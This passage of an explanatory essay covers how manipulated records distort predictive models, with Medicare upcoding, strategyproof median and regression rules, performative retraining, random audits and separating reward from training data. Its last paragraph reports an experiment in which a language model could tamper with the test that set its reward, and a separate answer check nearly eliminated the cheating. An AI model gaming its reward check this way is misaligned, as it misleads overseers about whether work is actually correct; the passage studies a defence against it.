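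Kaur and colleagues also tested their method on simulated Medicare data, because nobody has released individual records that show which diagnoses are upcoded. They used software from Enache and Rose's *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment* (2026). The software generates realistic combinations of illnesses from older Americans' reports of their own health in a large survey. Kaur and colleagues simulated 5,000 patients and treated Medicare's published weights as the true effects of each condition. They then simulated upcoding, using published estimates of how much more often private plans report certain conditions.

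Their method kept 25 of the 30 condition categories that occurred in the data and shrank the weights. Its error was about 40 per cent lower than that of ridge regression on all 30. It also did better than dropping the ten groups of diagnoses that contribute most to intense coding, as health policy researchers had proposed. Six of those groups occurred in the simulated data, and the method kept all six. Keeping only 20 categories, which meant dropping some of the six, gave the lowest error, but the difference was tiny.

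The simulation favours the method because both the costs and the upcoding follow the equations that the method assumes. It also makes manipulation equally easy for every insurer. If the payer knew exactly how easy, it could keep the weights it would use without manipulation and adjust the intercept to cancel the inflation, and no choice of features could improve on that.

Shrinking the weights is more useful when the payer doesn't know how much insurers will inflate the features. Suppose a feature's true weight is 1 and insurers inflate the feature by between 0.5 and 2.5 times the weight the payer gives it. If the payer keeps the full weight and subtracts 1.5, the middle of the range, the inflation could add an error of up to 1. Halving the weight and subtracting nothing limits the added error to 0.64. By Kaur and colleagues' formula, halving the weight and subtracting 0.375 would limit it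 to about 0.31, so using both corrections works best.

### Rules that make lying pointless

A rule is *strategyproof* if a data source can never get a result it prefers by misreporting. The median is a simple example. Suppose five shop managers report demand for a coat as 10, 20, 30, 50 and 90, and head office will send every shop the same number. Each manager wants that number to be as close as possible to their own demand. The mean is not strategyproof here. It would give each shop 40 coats, but the manager who needs 50 can raise it to exactly 50 by reporting 100.

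The median is 30, and the same lie doesn't change it. This manager can move the median only by reporting less than 30, which would take it further from 50. Managers who need less than 30 can likewise only move the median away from what they need, and the manager who needs 30 already has the preferred result.

The idea extends from one number to a regression. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) builds on earlier work showing that a regression is strategyproof if it minimises the sum of the absolute errors, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. Even if a group of sources coordinate their lies, no member can gain unless another member loses. Ordinary regression, which minimises squared errors, isn't strategyproof.

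The guarantee holds only if everyone knows the features, so that sources can falsify only the labels, and each source wants the prediction to be close to its own true value. An insurer violates the second condition because it wants a higher payment, whether or not that payment is accurate. If the manager who needs 10 coats wanted as many as possible, reporting 100 would raise the median from 30 to 50. Managers at the fashion chain Zara, the usual real example in this literature, did inflate their requests when popular items were scarce, and they may well have wanted more than their true demand. The ambulance dispatcher fits this condition even less, since he alters times to improve a rating and may not care what the model predicts.

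Strategyproof rules can also be inaccurate. Chen and colleagues prove that, in some cases, every such rule has at least twice the squared error of ordinary regression, so any rule that always stays close to ordinary regression must be open to manipulation. *Strategyproof Learning with Advice* (Balkanski and Zhu, 2024) explains that when each source supplies many records and the model predicts a single number, the best guarantee a strategyproof rule can offer is an absolute error no more than three times the minimum.

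Suppose just over half the shops have 1s in just over half their records, and every other record is 0. Only about a quarter of all records are 1, so predicting 0 would be best. But the shops with mostly 1s would prefer a prediction of 1, and could get it by reporting only 1s. The strategyproof rule takes the median for each shop and then the median of those medians, which is also 1. Under this rule the shops have no reason to lie, but the prediction is wrong for about three-quarters of the records instead of one-quarter.

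An outside estimate can reduce this extra error. Balkanski and Zhu add copies of head office's forecast to the reports before taking the final median. With one setting, the error is at most 1.5 times the minimum if the forecast is right and at most 9 times if it is badly wrong, compared with at most 3 times without the forecast. Outside estimates generally do not help when the model has to choose between categories.

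### Repeated retraining

Many organisations respond to changing data by refitting the model regularly. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, prove that, for a suitably smooth and curved loss, refitting settles on a stable model if:

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of its minimum, and β measures how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss. In other words, the data must not react too strongly to the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that if any of the conditions fails, refitting is not guaranteed to settle.

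In the one-feature example with unequal manipulation, refitting changes a weight of *w* to 1/(1 + w²). Starting from the honest weight of 1, the model moves to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and settles at 0.68. If the dishonest half inflate by six times the weight instead of twice the weight, the first refit lowers the weight to 0.1, which leaves so little reason to manipulate that the next refit raises it to 0.92. The weight eventually alternates between about 0.87 and 0.13. A stable weight of 0.40 exists, but refitting never reaches it. The model would reach it here by moving only halfway to the refitted weight each time.

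*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that when predictions strongly affect the data, a single stable model may not exist or may be impractical to compute, but a mixture of several models can still be stable.

A penalty on large predictions can also make refitting settle. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a video platform that displays videos more prominently if it expects people to watch them for longer, which makes people watch them for longer. Let *s* be the part of the watching time that doesn't depend on the model and *f* the share of the last prediction that feeds into the next outcome. With a penalty δ, refitting settles at:

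s ÷ (1 + δ − f)

This holds if *f* is positive and less than 1 + δ. With *f* at 1.5 and no penalty, the predictions grow without limit. With a penalty of 1, they settle at 2*s*, which is half the actual watching time but still ranks the videos correctly. The ranking can fail if *f* differs between videos. Suppose one video has an *s* of 1 and an *f* of 0.2, and another has an *s* of 0.8 and an *f* of 0.5. Without a penalty, their predictions settle at 1.25 and 1.6, so the worse video ranks first.

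Records can be false even when the manipulation doesn't depend on the model. Suppose an ambulance dispatcher marks ambulances that narrowly miss the target time as on time, whatever the model predicts. Refitting then treats these false labels as a stable signal. A model fitted to one village's records gives a 70 per cent chance of a prompt ambulance at first and after every refit, although the true chance is 40 per cent.

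Stability is a poor guide to accuracy even when every outcome is true. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the only stable model can be the worst one. In one version of their example, the model is a single number θ between −10 and 10, the resulting data point *z* is 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Refitting to that data point changes θ to 0.75θ, so repeated refitting shrinks it toward zero, the only stable value. But the loss after the data respond is −θ²/4, which is highest at zero and lowest at −10 and 10. The example is artificial, and Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond weakly. In the one-feature example, the stable weight had an error of 0.32, not much above the minimum of 0.29.

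Decisions can also leave gaps in the data needed for refitting. A bank, for example, learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that refitting only on accepted applicants can lead the model away from the stable point it would otherwise reach. The paper's alternative accounts for uncertainty about rejected applicants and keeps the model within a limited distance of that point.

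### Random audits

A random audit compares a sample of entries with better evidence, such as patients' charts or a vehicle's location log. It can deter manipulation and measure how much remains.

Whether audits deter cheating depends on the penalty. Suppose a false diagnosis earns an insurer $2,000 and the payer audits 1 per cent of entries. If the insurer only has to return the $2,000 when caught, cheating is still profitable, because it keeps the money 99 times out of 100. To remove the expected gain, the payer would have to add a penalty of $198,000 per false entry caught, or $38,000 if it audited 5 per cent. The payer can avoid such large penalties by applying the error rate in the audited sample to all of the insurer's payments for that diagnosis and recovering that share. On average this takes back everything the insurer gained from false entries, but leaves it no worse off than if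 it had reported honestly.

Penalties for insurers can be large. Kaur and colleagues cite a 2026 settlement in which affiliates of Kaiser Permanente paid $556 million to resolve allegations under a law against false claims on the government. According to Enache and Rose, such cases against Medicare insurers have relied largely on whistleblowers and manual audits. Insurers therefore can't easily predict their chance of being caught. The settlement also doesn't show how many false entries the threat of penalties prevented.

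Measuring the misreporting rate requires a random sample, which the government's audits of high-risk Medicare diagnoses did not use. If 80 of 400 randomly chosen entries are false, the rate is 20 per cent, give or take about 4 points. The payer can then correct the clinics' fitted weight of $8,000 by dividing it by 0.8, the share of entries that are true. The result is $10,000, with a likely range of about $9,500 to $10,500. The audit would take 200 hours at half an hour per chart. Repeating it for all 115 categories in Medicare's formula would take 23,000 hours, and separate estimates for each insurer would take many times more.

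Audits can make a model less accurate if they stop only some of the manipulation. When everyone inflates equally in the one-feature example, an intercept removes all the error. If audits then make half the recorders honest, and the model's inputs don't identify which half, the lowest possible error rises from 0 to about 0.14. Kaur and colleagues suggest using audits to make manipulation equally difficult across features, which would make a single ridge penalty more effective. The same reasoning supports making it equally difficult across recorders.

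The available evidence limits what an audit can catch. Auditors will pass a true diagnosis even if an insurer found it by searching charts for conditions it could be paid for, and they cannot find patients whom a surgeon turned away. They will also disagree about borderline entries, as the two teams of coders did in Shing and colleagues' comparison.

### Information from people with no stake

Patients gain nothing from their insurer's risk score, so their own accounts of their health might replace the insurer's diagnoses. Kaur and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Bellerose and colleagues report that adding patient survey data to diagnosis codes made Medicare's risk adjustment more accurate.

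A survey doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. In the one-feature example, the true feature has a variance of 1. A survey that measures it with random error but no manipulation does as well as the manipulated record at its best weight if the error has a variance of about 0.4, or a correlation of about 0.84 between the survey answers and the truth. A less accurate survey could still help if the model used both the survey and the record.

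Rare conditions are a bigger problem. The survey behind the simulated Medicare data was large, but only 30 of the 115 condition categories appeared among the 5,000 simulated patients, partly because privacy rules kept rare combinations of illnesses out of the exported data. Respondents also forget diagnoses or never receive them, and a larger sample doesn't correct an error that most of them share.

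Patients might stop answering impartially once their answers affected payments. An insurer would have a reason to coach its members or to encourage the sickest to respond. A similar problem arose in China, where the private firms that had taken over pollution monitoring got their contracts from local governments. A payer could reduce the risk in a patient survey by running it itself and choosing the respondents at random.

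The best evidence for having records made by people with no stake in them comes from New York's school exams. The suspicious spikes at the pass marks disappeared when teachers from other schools took over the grading. This required moving papers or teachers between schools, but no new statistical method. It also produced unmanipulated scores for every pupil, which a statistical correction for the spikes cannot do.

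### Separating reward from training

An organisation can also pay or judge people by one set of records and train its models on another. Medicare already does this in part by fitting its payment formula to records from traditional Medicare. This keeps the private plans' upcoding from distorting the formula's weights, but upcoding can still inflate the payments those plans receive.

One drawback of separation is that the records used for training may be less complete, as traditional Medicare's are. For unmanipulated training data, Kaur and colleagues suggest using records from before the model was in use or from a programme that doesn't reward manipulation. Older records go out of date as treatments and prices change, and people in another programme may differ in ways that the records don't show.

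For the ambulance service, separation could mean using automatic location logs both to judge crews and to train the model, and using dispatchers' entries only to run the service. Dispatchers would then have little reason to change a time. If the service used the logs only for training and kept judging crews by dispatchers' entries, the labels would be accurate but the published response times would still be false.

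Khalifa and colleagues' experiment with arithmetic puzzles provides direct evidence that a separate check can protect a trained model. The language model could tamper with the test that determined its reward, but not with the researchers' own check of each answer. Using that check to clean the training examples nearly eliminated cheating. The check was easy to run because a computer can verify arithmetic, and most of the work people want language models to do can't be verified that way.
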